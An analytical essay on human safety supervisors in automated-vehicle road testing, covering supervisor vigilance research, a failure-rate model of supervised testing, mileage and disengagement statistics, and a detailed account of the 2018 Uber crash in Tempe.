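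*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 current and former supervisors from eight companies in China. Their experience as supervisors ranged from six months to five and a half years, and many had previously driven taxis or worked for ride and delivery platforms. All had worked with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Since neither could handle everything on public roads, the supervisors had to judge continuously whether the car would cope, and to take over before it got into danger.

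The supervisors preferred practice to theory, and were more willing to learn from failures and colleagues than from smooth drives and lessons. This preference supports AVSC's use of failure drills, but doesn't show that the drills work. It also suggests a danger that supervisors will learn from failures in traffic if their company stages too few on a closed course.

Chu and colleagues found tension between companies and individual supervisors over the transfer of control, and uncertainty about who was responsible when something went wrong. They conclude that supervisors have to take on risks that build up earlier in development. This conclusion applies to a test programme that sends a poorly tested car onto the road and expects the supervisor to deal with it.

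The interviews do not show how often these supervisors missed a failure or how fast they reacted. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social platforms and referrals, and relied on what the participants chose to tell them. Supervisors may also be unaware of failures they missed, unless the car crashed or somebody reviewed the recording.

Waymo has observed professional supervisors, whom it calls autonomous specialists, for many years. Favaro and colleagues describe training on a closed course and in defensive driving, education about fatigue, and regular surveys in which specialists rate their sleepiness from 1 to 9. Specialists who report a 6, which means some signs of sleepiness, should consider taking an extra break and then complete the survey again. The programme has 20 countermeasures, which suggests that selection and training alone are not enough.

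Favaro and colleagues cite aviation studies in which researchers observed microsleeps and reduced brain activity in airline pilots during passive monitoring, despite the pilots' extensive training. A pilot at cruising altitude usually has more time to recover from such a lapse than a supervisor on a city street.

### Whether training, a second person and monitoring help

Training plausibly helps most with understanding and acting. A supervisor who knows that the car struggles with roadworks will look for trouble there, and one who has practised overriding the steering is less likely to fumble. But none of the studies above compares trained and untrained supervisors facing the same silent failure, so they don't show how many tenths of a second training saves or how many more failures it helps supervisors catch. In the Google trial, two hours of instruction did not prevent inattention, but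 the trial doesn't show what several weeks would have done.

The evidence on having a second person in the car is more direct but mixed. Cockram and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment by Bier and colleagues in which a co-driver and a trivia game each delayed fatigue. They also cite research by Mahajan and colleagues in which a simple voice agent spoke to drivers every three minutes during a half-hour Level 3 drive. Drivers with the agent were less sleepy and had no microsleeps, and a follow-up reported that they were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. This is a relative improvement, so if 60% had succeeded without the agent, about 83% would have succeeded with it.

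Cockram and colleagues then tried a voice agent on a test track. Forty ordinary drivers each spent 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype, and 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with the agent near the end. The researchers judged from video, sleepiness ratings and interviews that the agent helped people stay vigilant. They did not use these measures to time responses to silent failures, and one short conversation is weak evidence of how the agent would affect vigilance over a full shift.

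Favaro and colleagues report that putting a second specialist in Waymo's vehicles is not enough to guard against fatigue. The second person sits to one side, cannot see the supervisor's face clearly and may be busy with other work. Specialists took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report colleagues they liked. They sometimes timed their extra breaks to suit the other person, or assumed that all was well until the other person mentioned a problem. These observations come from investigations and listening sessions within Waymo's programme, not from a controlled comparison, but they explain how a second specialist can add less safety than the first.

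The two sets of findings are compatible, because conversation can keep a supervisor awake even if the co-driver is bad at judging when the supervisor is tired. AVSC's restriction on conversation could remove some of this benefit if crews take it to mean they should stay silent. Talking about the road seems a reasonable compromise. For example, the voice agent in Cockram and colleagues' experiment asked drivers what they could see around them.

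Attention monitoring can correct some obvious lapses. If a supervisor looks down at a phone, a camera with an immediate alarm can bring their eyes back to the road. Recordings that staff review later can reveal bad habits and lead to retraining, but they cannot help at the moment of a failure. In the Google trial, people misbehaved even though they knew a camera was running.

A camera is less useful when the supervisor is looking in the right direction but does not realize the need to act. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that eyes on the threat and hands on the wheel are not enough to establish that a driver is engaged. A supervisor may see a cyclist and assume that the ADS has detected the cyclist too. An eye-tracking system would record the supervisor as attentive up to the moment the car failed to slow down.

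Companies could get better evidence by testing supervisors on their own closed courses. After an hour or more of uneventful supervision, an instructor could trigger a silent failure and measure the time from the first wrong command to effective braking or steering. The company could vary the fault and its timing, and compare crews with and without a co-driver or an attention alarm to see whether either helps. It should record how many failures supervisors miss, as well as their average response time for those they catch. As with 30 clean runs of the vehicle, 30 successful interventions in a row would still allow a miss rate of up to 10%, and even that limit would apply only to supervisors, faults and shifts like those in the test.

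## Why training cannot make up for an unreliable system

A supervisor who misses one failure in fifty may be good enough for one car and not for another, because the cars may fail at very different rates. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) therefore treat the supervisor and the test vehicle as one combined system. The failures that reach other road users include the product of two numbers:

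rate of uncorrected failures = L × p.

L is the rate of hazardous failures, meaning ADS errors that would lead to a crash or serious danger if nobody intervened. The supervisor fails to correct such an error with probability p, whether by missing it, reacting late or doing the wrong thing.

Training lowers p, and engineering lowers L. Koopman and Osyk argue that people supervise a car less well as its failures become rarer, so p tends to rise as L falls. If they are right, a company can't just work on whichever is cheaper to reduce, as it could if p and L were independent and halving either halved the harm.

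### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk describe five regions, from a car that barely works to one that hardly ever fails.

| Region | How the car fails | What this means for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Often and dangerously, perhaps every few seconds | The supervisor should end the test, and the car does not belong on a public road |
| 2 | Fairly often, but most of the time it works or does no harm | The supervisor expects trouble and stays attentive, but may still respond badly or eventually tire |
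| 3 | Infrequently | The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and it usually detects the failure and gives a warning | Even a fairly inattentive supervisor can cope well enough |
| 5 | Essentially never | The supervisor is there in case this belief is wrong |

Region 3 is called the valley of degraded supervision. A car in this region still fails often enough to hurt people, but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. A company that relaxes its supervision as the software improves, which sounds reasonable, may do so just as the car enters this region.

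According to Koopman and Osyk, a credible safety case for road testing has to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that they handle failures adequately, and that the car's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise. Training records can help with the first two points, but the third is about the vehicle.

Their two curves, one for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder, are hypothetical. On the second curve, the supervised car is for a while more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver. Research on complacency supports the general direction, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, also expect better software to reduce drivers' ability to intervene when needed. But nobody seems to have measured p for professional supervisors at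 several different failure rates, so the valley's start and depth are guesses. The valley may not exist for every car, because the danger increases only while p grows by a larger factor than L shrinks. If p doubles while L falls a hundredfold, testing becomes 50 times safer.

### Three imaginary test cars

The numbers below are invented to show how this can happen. The last column uses the imaginary fleet of 20 cars, which drives 4,000 miles a day.

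| Car | Hazardous failures (L) | Share not corrected (p) | Uncorrected failures (L × p) | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million miles | One every 250 days |
| B | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles | One every 125 days |
| C | 1 per million miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2 million miles | One every 500 days |

Car B fails 100 times less often than car A, but it is twice as dangerous to test because its supervisor is 200 times as likely to miss a failure. Car C is the safest of the three, although its supervisor catches only half the failures.

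Attention might fall this far because supervisors of more reliable cars rarely have to correct a hazardous failure. Each car covers 200 miles a day. If one person supervises each car all day, the supervisor of car A has to correct two hazardous failures per shift, the supervisor of car B has to correct one every 50 shifts, and the supervisor of car C, working 250 shifts a year, would wait about 20 years for one.

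### Failures too fast for anyone to correct

The company testing car B might decide to train its supervisors harder. To see how much this could achieve, p has to be split in two:

p = f + (1 − f)q.

Here f is the share of hazardous failures that happen too fast for anyone to correct. Training lowers only q, the probability that the supervisor fails to correct one of the other hazardous failures.

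If the ADS suddenly steers towards the next lane, accelerating sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the car moves a metre in the first second. That may be all the space between it and a lorry. The alert supervisor in the earlier example needed two seconds to recognise a failure and brake firmly. A supervisor with both hands on the wheel would react faster, but might still be too late to avoid a collision.

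If 1% of car B's failures are of this kind, f is 0.01 and q is also about 0.01, which together give the original 1 in 50. If the company then trains perfect supervisors, who correct every failure that anyone could, q falls to zero and p to 1 in 100, but the car still has one uncorrected failure per million miles. This halves the harm, and further training cannot reduce it. The engineers could have achieved the same reduction by halving L, provided the supervisors stayed as attentive as before.

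This split also shows that a person can safely supervise an unreliable car only if nearly all its failures develop slowly. Car A's supervisor can correct all but one in 10,000 failures only if at most one in 10,000 is too fast to correct. If 1% were too fast, as in car B, even a perfect supervisor would face an uncorrectable failure every 10,000 miles.

A developer can lower f only by changing the vehicle or the test, for example by limiting how sharply the ADS can steer, driving more slowly or adding a warning. Fixing the failures that supervisors usually catch doesn't help. In a million miles, car B has 100 hazardous failures, one of which happens too fast to correct. If engineers fix nine-tenths of the other 99, about 11 of the 100 remain. The car then has hazardous failures about one-ninth as often, but the uncorrectable one still occurs once per million miles.

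The value of p also has to be measured on failures like those the car really has. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay defending supervised road testing, expects the car's errors and the supervisor's to be fairly independent. People may even concentrate harder in the complex traffic where the car is most likely to fail. But a pedestrian in a dark coat is hard for both cameras and people to see. Suppose supervisors miss 1 failure in 100 in daylight drills, but a fifth of the car's failures happen in the dark, where supervisors miss 1 in 10. Then p is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028, nearly three times the figure from the drills.

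### What a million supervised miles show

Suppose a company drives a million miles with supervisors and has no crash. If every uncorrected failure would have caused a crash, the rule of three puts the rate of uncorrected failures below 3 per million miles. That limit applies to L × p, the rate of hazardous failures times the chance that the supervisor does not correct one, and not to L itself. If p were known to be a constant 1 in 50, L could be 50 times higher, at 150 per million miles or one failure per 6,700 miles. Without supervisors, the fleet could then have a hazardous failure every 40 hours.

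The better the supervisors are, the less a clean record proves about the car. If they let through only one failure in 1,000, the same million miles would be compatible with a hazardous failure every 330 miles. In reality, the share of failures they let through, p, is neither known nor constant, so the company can't do this calculation with confidence. It also can't safely apply the record to the next software release, because supervisors may become less attentive as the car improves.

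Miles driven without a supervisor measure how well the car drives, apart from any help it gets from remote staff, but companies have to drive a great many of them. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim Tesla's head of AI made in July. Taken at face value, the claim puts the rate of notable incidents below one per 127,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, according to *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs). A driver who crashed at that rate would have a 47% chance of completing 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash. Tesla's figure also depends on what the company considers notable.

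### Simulating what the supervisor prevented

To estimate L from supervised driving, engineers have to work out which interventions prevented a crash. They do this by simulating what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened, a method called counterfactual simulation.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes how engineers simulate what would have happened if the supervisor had not taken over. They start the simulated car with the real car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, then give the software the recorded sensor data and let it continue driving. If the simulated car's path overlaps another road user's recorded path, they also simulate how that person would have braked or swerved. If the two still collide, the engineers estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact. Waymo used the software that was in the car at the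 time, because newer versions had already been improved using lessons from these events.

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix and were in 19 real contacts, or one per 320,000 miles. Waymo estimates that without the supervisors there would have been 46, or one per 130,000 miles. By that estimate, counting only real contacts would have understated the cars' unsupervised contact rate by a factor of 2.4. Some contacts were trivial, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user, so these figures are not a direct estimate of L.

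Supervisors could apparently prevent most collisions at an angle, which typically happen at junctions, but could do little when another driver ran into the back of the car. Of the 15 collisions at an angle, 14 were simulated, compared with only two of the 16 rear-end collisions. The totals also include one contact during 65,000 driverless miles.

Waymo calls the simulations informative but not definitive. Their results depend on assumptions about how other drivers would react. In one case, a car was coming towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to avoid it. If they had assumed an alert driver, they might have recorded no collision. Waymo's model also used a single fixed response for ordinary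 drivers, although real drivers' responses vary.

The method can also miss failures because it starts with an intervention by the supervisor. If the car passes dangerously close to a cyclist and the supervisor doesn't react, the cyclist may escape by luck. Engineers will find this failure only if they search the whole recording for near misses.

Even so, interventions give an estimate of L much sooner than crashes do. Suppose the imaginary fleet drives 100,000 miles in 25 days. Supervisors intervene 200 times, and simulation shows that ten of these interventions prevented a crash. If no other hazardous failures occurred, the estimate of L is one per 10,000 miles, with a 95% range from about one per 5,400 to one per 21,000, which is precise enough to be useful.

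The same 25 days provide very little information about p. A supervisor who leaves up to 26% of hazardous failures uncorrected could still plausibly correct ten out of ten. Showing that p is below 1 in 50 would require supervisors to correct 150 hazardous failures in a row, which at this rate would take 1.5 million miles in traffic. Closed-course drills are a much safer way to collect that evidence, even if they don't perfectly match the car's real failures.

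### Why disengagement counts mislead

A falling number of disengagements, the term companies use for each time automated driving ends, does not by itself prove that a car is safer. Disengagements are simple to count, and the figures are easy to find because some regulators require companies to report them.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since at least 27 did, Waymo's cars must have had more than 27,000 disengagements in 2019, or at least one every 230 miles. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* mentions that Google or Waymo once reported 80,000 miles between occasions when the car truly needed help. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, since the 230-mile figure includes every disengagement, whatever the reason.

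*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calls it wrong and potentially dangerous to measure safety by disengagement rates. Supervisors sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. They also miss dangerous situations that happen to end well. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements can encourage its supervisors to wait longer before taking over.

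A falling intervention count may even mean that testing has become more dangerous. Suppose a car has ten hazardous failures per 100,000 miles, and supervisors correct 98% of them. On average, they make 9.8 necessary interventions and miss 0.2 failures. If their attention then declines and they correct only 80%, uncorrected failures rise tenfold, to 2. Necessary interventions fall to 8, which the company would report as an 18% improvement.

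In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that the models could help plan future tests, but they advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Software that improves on average over 51 months may still get worse in the latest update, and the forecast will not reflect this until the new version has failed a few times.

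### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far an automated car would have to drive to prove itself as safe as a human driver. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three again, an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

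This is the best case because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. But Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show that rates of injuries and reported crashes were no higher than those of human drivers.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, lists other estimates in the billions, from Volvo and Mobileye, and notes that the models behind them use a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. That approximation is poor when there are few events. But the 275 million figure doesn't depend on the approximation, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it directly from the probability of a run without failures.

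These mileage figures are for a car driving without a supervisor. If a supervisor prevents 49 of every 50 deaths the car would cause, the developer needs 50 times as many supervised miles to reach the same conclusion, or nearly 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the calculation should use what a developer already knows about the car before it reaches the road. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states how confident it is, before road testing, that the car meets some ambitious goal. The method then assumes the worst about everything the developer has not stated.

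In their main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Let r be the human fatality rate and g the goal, and suppose the developer is 90% confident that the car meets it. The odds are then 9 to 1. The worst case is that, if the car misses the goal, its fatality rate is just above r, since it is hardest to rule out a car that is only slightly too dangerous. Each mile without a death makes the safe car a little more likely, and after n such miles the odds have grown by a factor of e^((r − g)n). The developer wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human, so the odds must reach 19 to 1:

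9 × e^((r − g)n) = 19,

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (r − g) ≈ 69 million miles.

If the developer is only 10% confident at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the required distance is 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND figure.

A strong safety case before road testing therefore saves about 200 million miles of driving. This is probably the best mathematical argument for testing off the road first. But a developer would need extraordinary evidence to be 90% confident that a prototype is already 100 times safer than a human driver. Strigini accepts in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that claims strong enough to make up for the shortage of miles are not yet commonly believable.

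By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the required mileage from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. A major software update also adds to it. After 69 million miles without a death, a developer who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more miles, while one who is only 80% sure needs 170 million more.

Strigini suggests asking only whether the cars are likely to get through the next stretch of driving without a serious accident. If a company is already 90% confident that such accidents are extremely rare, a stretch without one gives roughly a 94% chance that the next stretch will also be free of them, even if the next is five times as long. A company could use this reasoning to expand its fleet in steps. At the first step, though, it has no record, so it has to rely almost entirely on what it learned before the car reached the road.

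### The case for supervised road testing

Someone can accept all of this and still defend road testing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* already treats the car and its supervisor as a pair and recognises that there may be a "valley of danger". It proposes comparing the pair with an ordinary driver. If the pair crashes no more often, a test car puts the public at no more risk than a person delivering pizza, a risk society accepts for much less benefit. Even car B may be tolerable by this standard, because its one uncorrected failure per 500,000 miles matches the essay's rate of police-reported accidents for ordinary drivers, although the severity might differ.

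Novices are also allowed to learn in traffic beside an instructor whose only control may be a second brake pedal. Only the novice learns from a mistake made in a lesson, whereas a correction to a test car's software can improve every car in the fleet.

Developers also cannot find every problem off public roads. Kalra and Paddock are often cited for the limits of road testing, but they call extensive testing on public roads essential because the conditions are so varied and unpredictable. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that banning tests of imperfect systems would amount to banning road testing. Engineers test the car on the road to find its defects, and they assign a supervisor because they expect to find some.

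Delaying automated cars may also lead to deaths. Strigini cites a RAND estimate that introducing the cars soon, when they would prevent 10% of road deaths, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they would prevent 90%.

Supervised testing has caused few serious injuries. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode from 2009 to 2015 and were in 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury and none a death. None of the contacts in Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles was likely to cause a severe injury. The cars that came out of this work now carry passengers without a driver. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study in which the safety gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest in Phoenix, where Waymo did much of its testing.

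### How far the case goes

This is a strong case, and a rule that kept every imperfect car off the road would be hard to defend. The safety record is reassuring about minor and moderate crashes but less informative about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.07 deaths in 6.1 million miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without a death gives an upper limit of 49 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 45 times the human rate. One company's record also doesn't show that another company's cars and supervisors are safe, as the death in Tempe demonstrated.

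Tesla's more recent record is mixed. Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all in robotaxis with a trained safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports 14 crashes by mid-January in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that two crashes involved injuries, both minor, though Dagens adds that Tesla later revised one report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

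Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor crash every 229,000 miles. Based on 14 crashes, the 95% range for its robotaxis is about one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles, so chance does not explain the gap. Differences in reporting might explain some of it. Companies must report events to the federal regulator that ordinary drivers may never report, and one of Tesla's reported crashes involved a bus and a stationary robotaxi. In the same comparison, Waymo's driverless cars have about one crash per 98,000 miles. The figures support the claim that serious injuries are rare in supervised testing, but not that a monitor reduces crashes to an ordinary driver's rate.

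People can also cause crashes by intervening. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving and a safety monitor was in the car. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator accelerated, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. L × p leaves out such crashes, so a developer has to add them when comparing its test cars with ordinary drivers.

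The comparison with novice drivers is weaker than it looks. A learner makes mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert, and the lesson usually ends within an hour or two. Those conditions resemble region 2. The supervisor of car B, however, may wait 50 shifts for a hazardous failure. Twenty cars with the same software may also all fail at the same junction, whereas 20 learners make different mistakes. The essay gives no crash figures for learners and instructors, so it doesn't show how dangerous the accepted practice is. In the essay, both learners and test cars also start in a car park or on a track, and move on once they have little more to learn there.

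Even a small share of fast failures, such as swerving or braking hard without warning, would make an early prototype dangerous however attentive the supervisor was, as the example of car A showed. The essay concludes from its other comparison, with cruise control, that no system is too poor to test with a supervisor. But although cruise control often needs correction, the reason is usually that the gap to the car ahead is closing, which the driver can see.

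Developers can find many failures in simulation or on a track, although some appear only in traffic. Leaving failures that could be found in those tests for the supervisor to find raises L and teaches engineers only what they could have learned more safely.

A company that wants to meet the pizza-delivery standard from the first day needs evidence about the vehicle, because it has to know that L × p is low enough before the car enters traffic. It can estimate p from drills, but it can estimate L only from simulation, track tests and tests of the separate parts.

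## The 2018 Tempe crash and later supervised programmes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had equipped with a prototype ADS. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, and one supervisor sat at the wheel.

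The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers the software, the supervisor and the company that employed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published it 20 months after the crash. Its investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of the supervisor and records of what her phone was streaming.

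### What the software recorded

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The ADS reported no sensor failure during the trip. It tracked her until the crash, but changed its classification of her several times.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
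| 5.2 | 99 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

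(The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds. The others follow from the recorded speeds.)

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The software kept changing the label of the woman as she walked steadily across the road, so it did not predict until the last moment that she would cross in front of the car.

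According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman in the Tempe crash as one.

The automated driving system had labelled the pedestrian a stationary object, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer to the right of her. She kept walking, so the plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later.

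### Action suppression and the braking limits

The ADS now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (this rate of increase is called jerk). Uber had programmed the ADS to respond with "action suppression", which withheld braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and while the supervisor had a chance to take over. The system did not alert her when this second began.

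Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not connect these with false alarms.

If the emergency continued after one second, the ADS would brake up to its limits, provided that this could still prevent the collision. If it could no longer prevent the collision, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber relied mainly on the supervisor to respond to such emergencies.

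These rules worked badly together. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the ADS was allowed to use. The Tempe car then travelled 19 metres closer to the hazard during the one-second delay. Unless the hazard had moved away or had never existed, the permitted braking would be even less adequate after the delay. So in most real emergencies, the ADS would sound an alert and slow down gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

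The same limits would have been enough if the software had recognised the danger earlier. At 44 mph the car travels 19.7 metres per second, and it needs 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to full permitted braking. In that time it covers

19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 25 metres

and slows to 19.7 − ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 14.8 metres per second. Stopping from there takes another 2.1 seconds and

14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres.

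The car needed a total of 41 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop. It was 107 metres from the woman when it first detected her and 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle. It could have stopped before reaching her until about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only 22 metres left.

The rough estimates below suggest that the one-second delay did less harm than late recognition and gentle braking limits. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn when it hit her at 39 mph. If the ADS had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the braking force would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. Police tests at the site showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9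 metres per second squared. Braking that hard after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to below 15 mph.

### Defects that earlier tests could have exposed

Uber already had the closed course and motorised dummies it needed to stage this situation. It trained its supervisors there to look out for jaywalkers, but it had not designed its software to anticipate them. Several supervisors told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

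Some tests would have missed the problem. The sensors tracked an object in the right place for more than five seconds, so a score that counted detections frame by frame might have looked good. A simulator that gave the planner a correct list of objects would have hidden the fault, because the label would have stayed "pedestrian" and the software might have predicted the crossing. To find it, engineers needed to run perception and prediction together on real sensor data, from a recording or on a track. Piazzoni and colleagues later deliberately produced much the same failure in simulation.

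The evidence on what Uber tested before the crash is indirect. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists recommendations from Uber's internal audit after the crash. The auditors wanted Uber to expand its set of formal track tests and "consistently require" software to pass them before road testing. They made the same recommendation about offline tests. Uber evidently had track tests, but it seems not to have always required software to pass them first. The recommendations do not establish which tests the software in the Tempe car had passed, or whether any of them involved a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

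Road experience had not exposed the fault clearly enough for Uber to fix it. The fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. If jaywalkers were as common as the supervisors said, the software must sometimes have handled them, or the supervisors must have taken over. Either way, a long record without a serious crash would not have shown that the software could handle a jaywalker it kept reclassifying.

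Uber's engineers did not need a test to discover action suppression, because they had written it into the software. But they could have tested its effect with a few track runs in which a dummy appeared late, to see how fast the car was still moving when it reached the dummy.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo sold the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the test car but switched off whenever Uber's ADS took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

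Volvo later simulated the crash with its warning and braking systems switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

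Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. Its stated speed range for pedestrian braking also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the Tempe car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a closed-course test with the same model at that speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. This makes Volvo's result much more believable.

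The warning alone might have left enough time to stop the car. A supervisor who looked up and braked fully within a second of hearing it would have had about 28 metres left, and the car needed 21 metres to stop from its speed at that point, decelerating at 0.92 g.

Uber had also removed the second employee from its cars. When the supervisor in the Tempe crash joined in June 2017, one employee watched the road from the driver's seat while another beside them recorded events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The supervisor began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

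The tablet made it easier to record events, but the supervisor now had to look away from the road to use it. She also had nobody beside her. Waymo found that colleagues may be poor judges of each other's fatigue, but a colleague would have found a television programme playing on a phone much easier to notice.

### The supervisor and the company's oversight of her

Uber prohibited supervisors from using phones while driving and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap.

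The safety driver looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about a second before it, while the car travelled nearly 100 metres. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its log recorded no interaction at that time. Even an alert at the start of action suppression would have come only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up.

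A camera recorded all of this, but Uber told the NTSB that it spot-checked the recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 supervisors who had broken the phone rule, and it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Because most checks followed a report, this number does not show how common phone use was.

Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any earlier video of this supervisor. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. It is not known whether she had watched programmes on earlier trips, but she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. A manager who watched even one minute of similar footage would probably have noticed how often she looked down.

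Uber's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager, formal safety plan or fatigue policy, and it applied its drug-testing rules inconsistently. It required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving, more than twice the interval AVSC later recommended. The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue or drugs impaired the supervisor, but it presented these weaknesses as signs of a poor safety culture, which also allowed the division to monitor its supervisors inadequately.

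### Was it mainly a failure of supervision?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

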